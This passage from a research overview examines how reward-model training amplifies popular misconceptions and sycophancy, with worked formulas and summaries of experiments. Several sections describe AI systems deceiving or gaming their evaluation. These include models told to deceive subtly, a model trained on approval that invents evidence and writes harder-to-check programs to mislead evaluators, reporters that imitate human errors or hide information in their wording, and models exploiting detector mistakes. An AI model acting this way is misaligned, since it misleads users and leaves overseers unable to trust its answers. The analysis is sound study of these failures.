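Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, which theorists usually call the base model, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. OpenAI's formula used $\beta$ for the size of the penalty, while the theoretical work described here uses $1/\beta$, so from here on a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure.

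Suppose the base model states the myth 30% of the time. The table gives the share of answers that state it after training.

| Labels | Reward gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single votes, 60% hold the myth | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| Majority of five, 60% hold the myth | 0.77 | 48% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Single votes, 40% hold the myth | −0.41 | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |

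If 60% of raters favour the myth, training on single votes multiplies the odds of the myth by $1.5^\beta$, because 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. At $\beta = 10$, the model moves as far towards the myth as a Bayesian reasoner would after ten independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, all vouched for it, even though the raters favoured it only mildly.

Small differences in the rater pool can therefore matter greatly when opinion is almost evenly split, as it was on whether memory works like a video camera. A slight majority of Simons and Chabris's telephone sample believed this claim. If the claim again starts at a 30% share, single votes from that sample would raise it to 56% at $\beta = 10$. Single votes from their Mechanical Turk workers, slightly under half of whom believed the claim, would instead cut it to 11%.

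These figures depend on the strong assumptions that raters follow their own beliefs, the two answers differ only in the myth, the reward model fits the choices perfectly, and training reaches the exact optimum. The gap is sensitive to the assumptions about raters. If one in six believers chose the correction, perhaps because it was better explained, and everyone who knew better also chose it, the vote would be even and the gap would vanish. If instead a quarter of those who knew better went along with a user who had stated the myth, the myth would win 70% of the comparisons and the gap would double to 0.85.

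Variation in other qualities, such as length or clarity, distorts the calculation less. If these qualities make scores vary in the same way among myths and corrections, the extra weight cancels out and the gap alone still determines the result.

### When optimisation amplifies a falsehood

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general conditions under which this kind of training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. They considered only prompts in which the user states or implies the false belief. However, their optimisation results hold for any property of an answer, so they also apply to a neutral question about a popular myth.

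Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The reweighting formula gives every answer the weight $e^{\beta r}$. The average of $g$ after training is then the average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$ under the base model, divided by the average of $e^{\beta r}$, which is $Z$. Subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

$$E_{\text{trained}}[g] - E_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

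So the false belief becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the base model would write, the endorsing ones tend to carry more weight than the rest. Because $g$ takes only two values, Shapira and colleagues could simplify the right-hand side to

$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the base model's shares of endorsing and correcting answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights in the two groups. In the worked example with single votes and $\beta = 1$, setting the correction's score to zero gives it a weight of 1 and the myth a weight of 1.5. The change is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 / 1.15$, or about 9 points, which takes 30% to 39%.

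When optimisation pressure is weak, $\beta$ is small and $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change is roughly $\beta\, p_1\, p_0$ times the reward gap. Its direction then depends only on the sign of the gap, so training increases endorsements if they score higher on average than corrections. This is the mean-gap condition. For the worked example, the approximation gives 38.5% at $\beta = 1$, close to the exact figure, but an impossible 115% at $\beta = 10$.

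Under strong pressure, a positive gap no longer guarantees amplification, because the exponential weights favour the few answers with the highest scores. If every endorsement of a myth scores 1, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the other, an excellent one, scores 3, the average gap favours the myth by 0.85. Starting from 30% of answers, the myth rises to 37% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 13% at $\beta = 2$, where the excellent corrections receive most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues constructed a counterexample of this form. Conversely, a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still promote a falsehood if a few false answers are exceptionally persuasive.

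Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, except that only the order of the scores matters. Shapira and colleagues proved that the change in $g$ equals $N$ times the covariance between $g$ and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. This result is exact for best-of-N, whereas PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the reweighting formula.

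Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny gap can do as much harm as a large one. If every endorsement of a myth scores slightly above every correction, best-of-N returns the myth whenever it appears among the samples. If 30% of the model's answers endorse the myth, that happens 76% of the time with four samples and 99.7% of the time with 16, the number Anthropic used most often. Other variation in the scores makes a big difference here, unlike in the reweighting calculation. If length, clarity and so on spread the scores within each group with a standard deviation of one point, an average gap of 0.41 points means best-of-N selects the myth only about 46% of the time with 16 samples.

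### Models that already know the answer

The product $p_1 p_0$ in the simplified formula is largest, at 0.25, when the base model is equally likely to endorse or correct the belief. It is 0.21 at a base rate of 30% and about 0.01 at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effect nearly disappears when the base model is confident in its knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

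This is true for a given amount of pressure, but the stronger the pressure, the surer the base model must be. Training still multiplies the odds of the myth by the same factor, so only a base model that never stated the myth would be completely safe. In the worked example, a base model that states the myth 1% of the time would state it 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$, a minor increase, but 37% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

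This protection is probably among the weakest for popular myths. A model learns from human writing, which includes people's false beliefs. When most people hold a false belief, the base model has had many chances to learn it and raters are also likely to reward it, so the two problems compound each other. The base model seldom produces a strange error that few people make, and raters seldom choose it.

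### Which comparisons create the gap

To explain where a reward gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues looked at what they call mixed pairs, which compare an answer that endorses the false belief with one that corrects it. Comparisons between two endorsements or two corrections help the reward model rank answers within each group, but only mixed pairs determine how the two groups score relative to each other.

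Their measure of bias, the mixed-pair bias statistic, is an average over such pairs. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

$$B = E\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an endorsement, $y_0$ is a correction, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the endorsement. If raters' choices really do follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer has unlimited data, $B$ equals the reward gap. In the worked example every mixed pair has a probability of 0.6, so $B$ is 0.41, as before.

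How often raters prefer the falsehood doesn't determine the sign of the gap. Suppose nine in ten endorsements of a myth each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so badly written that it wins only 2% of the time. Raters choose the myth in 54% of mixed pairs. But the logarithm gives more weight to the rare heavy defeats, so $B$ is −0.02 and the reward model very slightly favours corrections on average. An audit that reported only win rates could therefore get the direction wrong when myths and corrections are this closely matched.

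Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a single score per answer can explain every comparison. For that case Shapira and colleagues proved that

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. The guarantee is rather weak. With $B$ at 0.41 and $\delta$ at 0.1, it ensures a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also built a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

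The theory thus makes a firm prediction about an ideal reward model and a looser one about real models. Whether real models have positive gaps has to be measured, and Shapira and colleagues found such gaps on a substantial minority of prompts.

### When the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers

When raters favour endorsements of a false belief because they hold it themselves, rather than out of deference to the user, Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. (*Epistemic Traps*, by contrast, puts the cause partly in the model. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that sycophancy can be stable because the model's own picture of feedback conflates agreement with correctness.)

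If self-agreement matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Somebody who writes that the sun is yellow when seen from space very probably believes it, while another rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that such author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than labelling by independent raters. Anthropic's early workers did author-coupled labelling when they judged replies to their own messages, and so does anyone who votes on answers to their own question.

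The conjecture is plausible, but separating the two roles would help least with the most widespread false beliefs. If only 10% of the pool hold a false belief, prompts that state it come from that 10%, so under coupled labelling nearly every rater of those prompts agrees with it. An independent rater has a 90% chance of not holding the belief, and switching to independent raters moves the gap from strongly positive to about −2.2. For a myth that 60% hold, the same switch reduces the gap only to 0.41, so the reward model still favours the myth.

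### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction to the reward. They asked which model, among all those that endorse users' false beliefs no more often than the base model does, stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. There is exactly one such model, and a developer can obtain it by running ordinary RLHF with a small change to the score:

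$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the developer applies the penalty only to prompts where that belief is false. In the worked example, if the user has stated the myth, $\lambda$ is exactly 0.41, the size of the reward gap. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the myth's reward removes that gap. Where corrections already carry more weight, $\lambda$ is zero and the rewards don't change.

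This fix leaves the reward model's other preferences unchanged, but it only stops training from making the model state the myth more often. A base model that stated the myth 30% of the time will still state it 30% of the time, because the correction has no effect on falsehoods learned in pretraining.

Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single $\lambda$ for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps the average rate of endorsement at the base model's level. The trained model can still endorse individual myths more often than that. In earlier work they cite, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their own minimal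 version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement. This is hard to build because an answer can endorse a claim through its tone or by what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A more basic obstacle for popular misconceptions is that someone has to know which prompts contain a false belief. If the developer asks the same pool of raters, 60% of whom think the sun looks yellow from space, a panel will usually mark a user who calls it yellow as correct and a user who calls it white as mistaken. The penalty would then discourage the chatbot from agreeing with the user who is right. The penalty would work as intended with a reliable list of false beliefs, but a developer who had such a list could also use it to correct the labels directly.

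### Predicting raters instead of reporting the truth

A reward model is supposed to predict what raters prefer, so it should be expected to reproduce their errors. A truthfulness classifier, however, is supposed to identify what is true. One might hope that a capable model, trained on textbooks as well as myths, would learn this task from mostly correct labels and disregard the few wrong ones.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued against relying on this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what the cameras will show, and may infer that a thief will tamper with them. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who watched the video. The reporter could be a direct translator, which converts what the system has inferred into an answer,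 or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give the same answers to questions that people answer correctly, so training on those questions cannot distinguish between them. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the choice between them as effectively a coin flip. But when people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake.

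Suppose that shared myths make 1% of the labels in a dataset wrong. A classifier that always favours the truth minimises its average logarithmic loss by being 99% confident, which gives a loss of 0.056. A classifier that predicts the raters' labels, myths included, with the same confidence has a loss of 0.010. Training pushes the classifier towards lower loss, and predicting the raters' labels instead of the truth lowers it by more than four-fifths.

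The argument applies to predictable mistakes. If the wrong 1% of labels came from random lapses in raters' attention, a model that predicts human beliefs could not predict which labels were wrong, so it would fit the data no better than a model that predicts the truth, unless it memorised individual examples. Widely shared misconceptions are among the most predictable human errors, so training rewards a model for imitating them.

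Christiano and colleagues first consider training only on questions simple enough for people to be very sure of the answers, in the hope that the model generalises honestly to harder ones. They find this plausible on its face, since the model has already worked out the facts and translating them may be the most natural way to answer. But people can be just as sure of myths, so selecting questions by confidence doesn't reliably exclude them. Even a set of easy questions with no wrong answers would fit both reporters equally well, so it wouldn't favour the honest one.

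Other replies try to break the tie by adding something to the training objective that would penalize a human simulator. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for such ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family.

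Several proposals would reward a reporter whose answers distinguish between situations that look identical to a person, but a human simulator could pass this test by varying its answers at random. Others would reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful, but a dishonest reporter could hide the helpful information in its choice of wording.

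A third group of proposals would penalise a reporter whose answer changes abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. This fails if the system stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change with a large effect. One could also compress the system's knowledge before the reporter sees it, to try to remove whatever would help the reporter predict what people believe. But the most efficient compression might itself be organised around human beliefs, and would then copy the same errors.

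These counterexamples do not show that real training produces human simulators. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they could describe a conceivable failure. The Alignment Research Center wrote that, with compression, it expects in practice to see something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation in others. A classifier could similarly report the truth on most subjects and repeat what people believe on the few where it had learned to do so from its labels.

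But wrong labels make all of these remedies harder to use. With perfect labels, the honest reporter and the imitator have the same loss, so a slight preference for honesty is enough to favor the honest reporter. With 1% mislabelled, as in the example above, that preference has to outweigh the imitator's advantage of 0.046 in average loss.

Popular misconceptions are nevertheless an easier case than the stolen diamond, where perhaps nobody outside the AI system knows what happened, so no one can supply the right label. A developer who suspects that raters are wrong about the colour of the sun from space can look it up in a reference book.

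## Experiments that pit a popular myth against its correction

Theory can predict when a reward model will favour a myth, but finding out how often real ones do requires measurement. The usual method is to write one answer that endorses the myth and one that corrects it, then see which a reward model scores higher or a rater chooses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the source of the yellow sun example, reported the first direct test of this kind on popular misconceptions.

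### A persuasive myth against two kinds of correction

About 75 of the study's 266 misconceptions came from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer falsely, and about 50 came from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about bad science in dieting and health. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches and GPT-4. In each prompt, the user stated the myth as their own opinion and asked for a comment.

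The experiments compared three kinds of answer. The bare correction was one sentence, such as "That seems wrong to me." The explained correction was a paragraph that refuted the myth, and the false answer was a paragraph that defended it. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote both paragraphs. For the false one, the researchers told it to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They wanted to test how well judgement holds up against a capable model that is trying to please. They describe no such selection for the explained correction, so the comparison favoured the myth.

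The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates the problem, since a reward model that favors explanation would score almost any good paragraph above a one-line correction. The false answer usually lost to the explained correction, but on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions it won 45% of the time (15 of 33). With so few items, the standard error is about nine points, so the rate for similar myths could plausibly be below a third or above a half.

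### What the crowd workers chose

Sharma and colleagues also showed five crowd workers per myth the false answer and the explained correction, and collected 1,330 choices. The instructions asked only which answer was better. The workers had not written the prompts, so this was independent labelling.

The workers tended to choose the correction, though less reliably on harder myths. The paper plots these results without stating the numbers, but the marks on the chart's scale stop at 40%, so workers probably chose the correction more often than the false answer even at the hardest level. The researchers suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve the reward model, which makes sense if most raters are right.

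This experiment is the best evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the surveys. The worked examples in the previous section assumed that raters vote according to what they already believe. Here, raters who had always thought the sun was yellow first read a paragraph about how the atmosphere scatters blue light, and some may have changed their minds before choosing. If so, fewer people will reward a myth than believe it, at least when the competing answer is well explained.

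But an average can hide the myths that matter most here, the ones almost everyone believes. If workers choose the false answer 35% of the time at some level, each myth at that level might fool about a third of them, and a larger panel would then label nearly all the myths correctly. Or a third of the myths might fool almost everyone, and a larger panel would then mislabel those myths more consistently. Five choices per myth are too few to show which is true of any single myth.

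### Hard for a model, not popular with people

Sharma and colleagues set the difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 whether each claim was true or false and ranking the claims by the probability it gave to "true", so the levels do not measure how many people hold a myth. That probability was below 1% for 76% of the claims, so it differs by less than one percentage point across the first six of the eight levels.

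The ranking can differ widely from the survey results. Level three includes both the learning-styles claim, which 93% of Macdonald and colleagues' largest group believed, and the claim that people use a tenth of their brains, which 36% believed. Level eight includes the claim that the sun is yellow, but also the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, and most people have probably never formed a view on that. Another level-eight item, that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing", is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers warn that some of their statements may be true and call the collection a proof of concept.

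So the 45% result means that one Anthropic reward model did badly on claims that a related Anthropic model was uncertain about. Raters' mistakes could have caused that, but so could falsehoods in the pretraining text or gaps in the model's knowledge. The crowd workers also did worse at the higher levels, so the ranking seems to reflect something about people. Ranking the same myths by survey results would have tested the effect of popularity directly.

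### Selecting answers with the same reward model

Sharma and colleagues then used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-N selection. They again told the helpful-only model to deceive, drew up to 4,096 answers for each myth, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Claude 2 judged whether that answer clearly refuted the myth.

Selection reduced the number of false answers overall, as the theory predicts when corrections tend to score higher. On the hardest myths, a perfect judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have left about 25% of the final answers false, because those samples contained no refutation. The Claude 2 reward model left about 75% false. So for roughly half of the hardest myths, a refutation was available but the reward model scored another answer above it.

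The researchers also tried to reduce false answers by putting a short exchange before the prompt in which the user asks for an assessment of the facts regardless of the user's beliefs. With this preface, the same reward model left fewer false answers. Its weights had not changed, so it already held some of the information needed to tell myth from fact but made too little use of it in its ordinary scores. A model that had learned the myths as facts would have gained little from such a request.

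Since few developers tell their models to deceive, a second set of tests used ordinary prompts. The tests measured three habits: giving a less accurate answer after the user suggests one, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and praising an argument more because the user likes it. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced the first two. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the poem mistakes and biased praise increased. In another Anthropic model, trained against a different reward model, deference to suggested answers and biased praise increased, while the poem mistakes showed no clear trend. All three habits were present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed to them.

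These results show that the reward models did not penalise deference enough to remove it, but they don't support a general rule that training on preferences makes models more deferential about facts.

### Reward gaps in public models

Anthropic's reward models are private, but Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three public ones, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their theorems link this gap to a model's later behaviour. All three reward models were trained on human comparisons, not AI feedback.

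The prompts came from a question set that Sharma and colleagues released. In some, the user tentatively suggests an answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 and calculated the reward gap.

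The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but they scored the myth higher on about 30 to 40% of them. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three models despite their different sizes.

The rate of positive gaps was also similar across the sets of questions. Some prompts came from TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are often things people believe, and others came from TriviaQA, an ordinary trivia collection where a wrong answer is seldom a widespread belief. If raters' shared misconceptions caused most of the positive gaps, TruthfulQA should have had noticeably more of them. The similar rates suggest a cause that affects both sets, such as a preference for agreement or the reward models' poor knowledge of facts.

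Style could also account for part of the gap. The two groups of answers were generated with different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. They acknowledge that reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone. Some prompts also had no factual content, including one about the model's favourite colour, which was among three that the researchers drew at random.

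Next they tested whether the gap predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, took fresh answers from a different language model, and used the reward model to choose the best of N. As N grew, the chosen answers endorsed the user's false belief more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Some agreement was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and choose the answers. But the gap also carried over from one model's answers to another's, which the theory alone did not guarantee. A public model also endorsed false beliefs more often after PPO than before it. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not train that model against the three reward models they had measured.

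### Stronger reward models in 2026

Better reward models still favor users' mistaken answers, though the best do so much less. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four models at or near the top of a leading benchmark and an older one, DeBERTa. They used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and kept only those where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user.

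| Reward model | Followed the user's wrong answer | Followed the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and the worst of them followed wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the best. The preference labels therefore can't explain all the variation.

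The filter isolates sycophancy, but it also removes the cases in which a reward model has learned a myth. If raters had taught a reward model that the sun is yellow, it would score "yellow" highest even without a hint from the user, and Fein and colleagues would have dropped the question. Shapira and colleagues did not filter their prompts this way, so their 30 to 40% may include both learned myths and sycophancy, in unknown proportions.

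Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the tendency to agree. They found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and subtracted it. This worked fairly well on biases about length and hedging but failed on agreement. Whenever the reward models followed wrong suggestions less, they also followed right ones less or got worse in some other way.

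The bias against hedging may also favor myths over their corrections. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An honest correction of a popular belief often needs qualifications, while the myth is usually easier to state flatly. For instance, learning styles exist as preferences but don't improve learning.

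A user's stated opinion may act as evidence as well as pressure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes tests of four recent chatbots in which researchers attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The chatbots followed an apparently credible expert or reference work far more often than they followed the user, and telling them that only a private grader would see the reply made little difference. The tests did not include reward models, but if those work similarly, a prompt that begins "I think the answer is" partly tests how much weight they give to an unsupported claim, whoever makes it.

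Experiments with planted biases confirm that a standard reward model can learn to favor agreement from its training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, such as 40%, and then tested several reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong. The standard Bradley–Terry model was generally the least accurate, particularly when the phrase was added often.

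### Wrong answers that become more convincing

In all these tests, a person or a reward model judges false answers that stay fixed, but training also changes the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examined whether a model trained for human approval gets better at defending its mistakes.

In the main task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies to a prompt they wrote. Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned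 twice as much for a correct decision.

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators approved its answers more often. The clearest evidence comes from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, evaluators accepted the wrong answer to these questions 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. With the Chatbot Arena votes, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task, where the reward depended on passing two simple tests, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators' overall approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, though the programs were barely more often correct.

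The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and built arguments that were consistent but untrue. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

The shift matters more for consensus labels than for single ones, because it raises an evaluator's chance of accepting a wrong answer from below one half to above it. If that chance were the same for every evaluator and every wrong answer, and evaluators judged independently, a majority of five would have accepted 33% of wrong answers before training and 77% after. If a developer then collected new labels on the trained model's answers, adding raters would make the labels worse.

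None of this involved popular myths. The evaluators had no prior beliefs about the passages, and they failed because they were short of time. Wen and colleagues also used models with about 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024. For myths, the result suggests that the share of raters who prefer the false answer may grow as the model learns to argue, whereas the worked examples in the previous section assumed it was constant. But a rater who already believes the myth needs no convincing, so any growth would have to come from raters who know it is false or are unsure.

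### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric-based reward model scores an answer on many separate criteria and adds up the weighted scores, which makes a bad incentive visible. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. They had three open-weight language models rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted weights that reproduced each model's rankings.

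The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, meaning that Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Replacing human raters with an AI judge and a written rule therefore does not guarantee that the rule shapes the reward. The researchers could see this fault and correct it by hand. They penalized sycophancy, trained models on the answers that then scored best, and asked those models to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. The stronger the penalty, the less the user's opinion affected the ratings. This also held for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

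Another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues comes closer to a shared false belief, though its subject is gender stereotypes. They deliberately corrupted preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations, then trained both ordinary and rubric-based reward models on them. Language models trained with the ordinary reward models largely picked up the bias, which also spread to film recommendations. With rubric-based rewards, the recommendations changed little, because no criterion recorded which sex a recommendation favoured, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

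The same reasoning should apply to myths. A general rubric has no criterion about the colour of the sun, so wrong labels on that question could at most slightly lower the weight on accuracy. But a judge still has to score each answer for accuracy, and if the judge mistakes the myth for fact, correct weights won't remove the error from its scores. No published test of these rubrics appears to have used factual misconceptions in place of stereotypes.

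A biased judge can look reliable and still make a model much less accurate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that chose the wrong answer to only 3.1% of a set of trivia questions after the user had voiced a false belief. The researchers told an AI judge to reward agreement with the user, then calculated the effect of training on its scores, using the reweighting formula from the previous section with $\beta = 4$. The calculated error rate was 37.7%. Because the researchers deliberately biased the judge, this result doesn't show how common such judges are.

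Their more useful finding is that repair depends on which answers are labeled. Before the training step, they gave the judge the true scores for a sample of answers. When the sample consisted of the model's typical answers, 97% of which were correct, the error after training was still above 33% with 256 labels. When they sampled answers that a model trained against the judge might plausibly give, about half were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1%. For popular myths, this suggests using a limited number of reliable labels on false answers that the reward model scores highly, since a random sample of ordinary answers would contain few of them.

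### No record of what the raters believed

Sharma and colleagues recorded only which answer each worker chose, so nobody can tell whether a worker who chose the answer that the sun is yellow already believed it, deferred to the user or had just been persuaded by the false paragraph. Shapira, Fein and their colleagues measured reward models, whose training data contain even less information about why people made their choices.

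Studies of users come somewhat closer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, and thought them less biased. These raters do hold the view in question, but the model is also agreeing with them personally, so the effect of their belief on the ratings can't be separated from the effect of their pleasure at being agreed with.

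None of these experiments recorded beforehand whether raters believed the myth and then compared believers' choices with non-believers'. A full test would also need prompts in which the user expresses no opinion, but nearly all the prompts in these experiments state or imply one.

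## What audits of existing preference data have found

Several groups of researchers have audited existing preference data to find out what the comparisons in an ordinary training set reward. Experiments with chosen myths don't show this, only how raters and reward models respond to the myths they are given. Much of the auditing uses the 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic released from its early work with crowd workers.

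### What the recorded choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* includes an audit of this kind alongside its experiments. The researchers drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. For each pair they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, which was friendlier, which agreed better with the user's beliefs, and so on through 23 features. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model:

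$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $a$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $b$ has more, and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is the feature's regression weight. The fitted model predicted the worker's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what a large model can learn about these choices.

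Matching the user's beliefs was the strongest predictor of which answer was preferred. Sounding authoritative came second and being truthful fifth. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56% of the time. The ranking slightly overstates the effect of belief-matching because it adds together two features (matching beliefs the user stated and matching beliefs the user implied) that the regression could not separate reliably. When the researchers refitted the model without some of the data or without one of the features, belief-matching stayed near the top, but authoritativeness sometimes ranked above it.

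When a user states a popular myth, the reward for matching the user's beliefs conflicts with the reward for truthfulness. Taken at face value, the weights imply that an answer endorsing the myth is preferred to a correction between 50% and 56% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. A well-explained correction can easily outweigh this slight preference, as it usually did when workers chose between myths and corrections directly. Even so, at $\beta = 10$ a 56% preference would multiply the odds of the myth by about 11.

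The regression is weak evidence about false beliefs in particular. GPT-4 labeled whether an answer agreed with the user, not whether the user was right, and most of what people say to a chatbot is presumably true or a matter of taste. GPT-4 also labeled which answer was more truthful. The researchers checked its labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, which supports the labels' reliability on ordinary facts. But if GPT-4 had learned the same myth the crowd worker believed, it would label the answer repeating the myth as more truthful, and the worker's preference for that answer would count as evidence that raters reward truth.

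### Factual errors that raters overlook

A rater's overall choice doesn't show whether they noticed an error and forgave it or never saw it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, separated the two by collecting new ratings. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people) for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

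A second experiment suggests that raters missed many of the errors. The researchers told the models, in an instruction hidden from the workers, to answer cautiously or assertively. They also checked a subset of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
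| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the differences within their column are rough, but the gap between the columns is too wide to be explained by sampling error. Among assertive answers, the workers flagged about one for every eleven the researchers flagged, even though the instructions told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), although good answers may just sound more assertive.

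Workers' general opinion of an answer also affected how factual they judged it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

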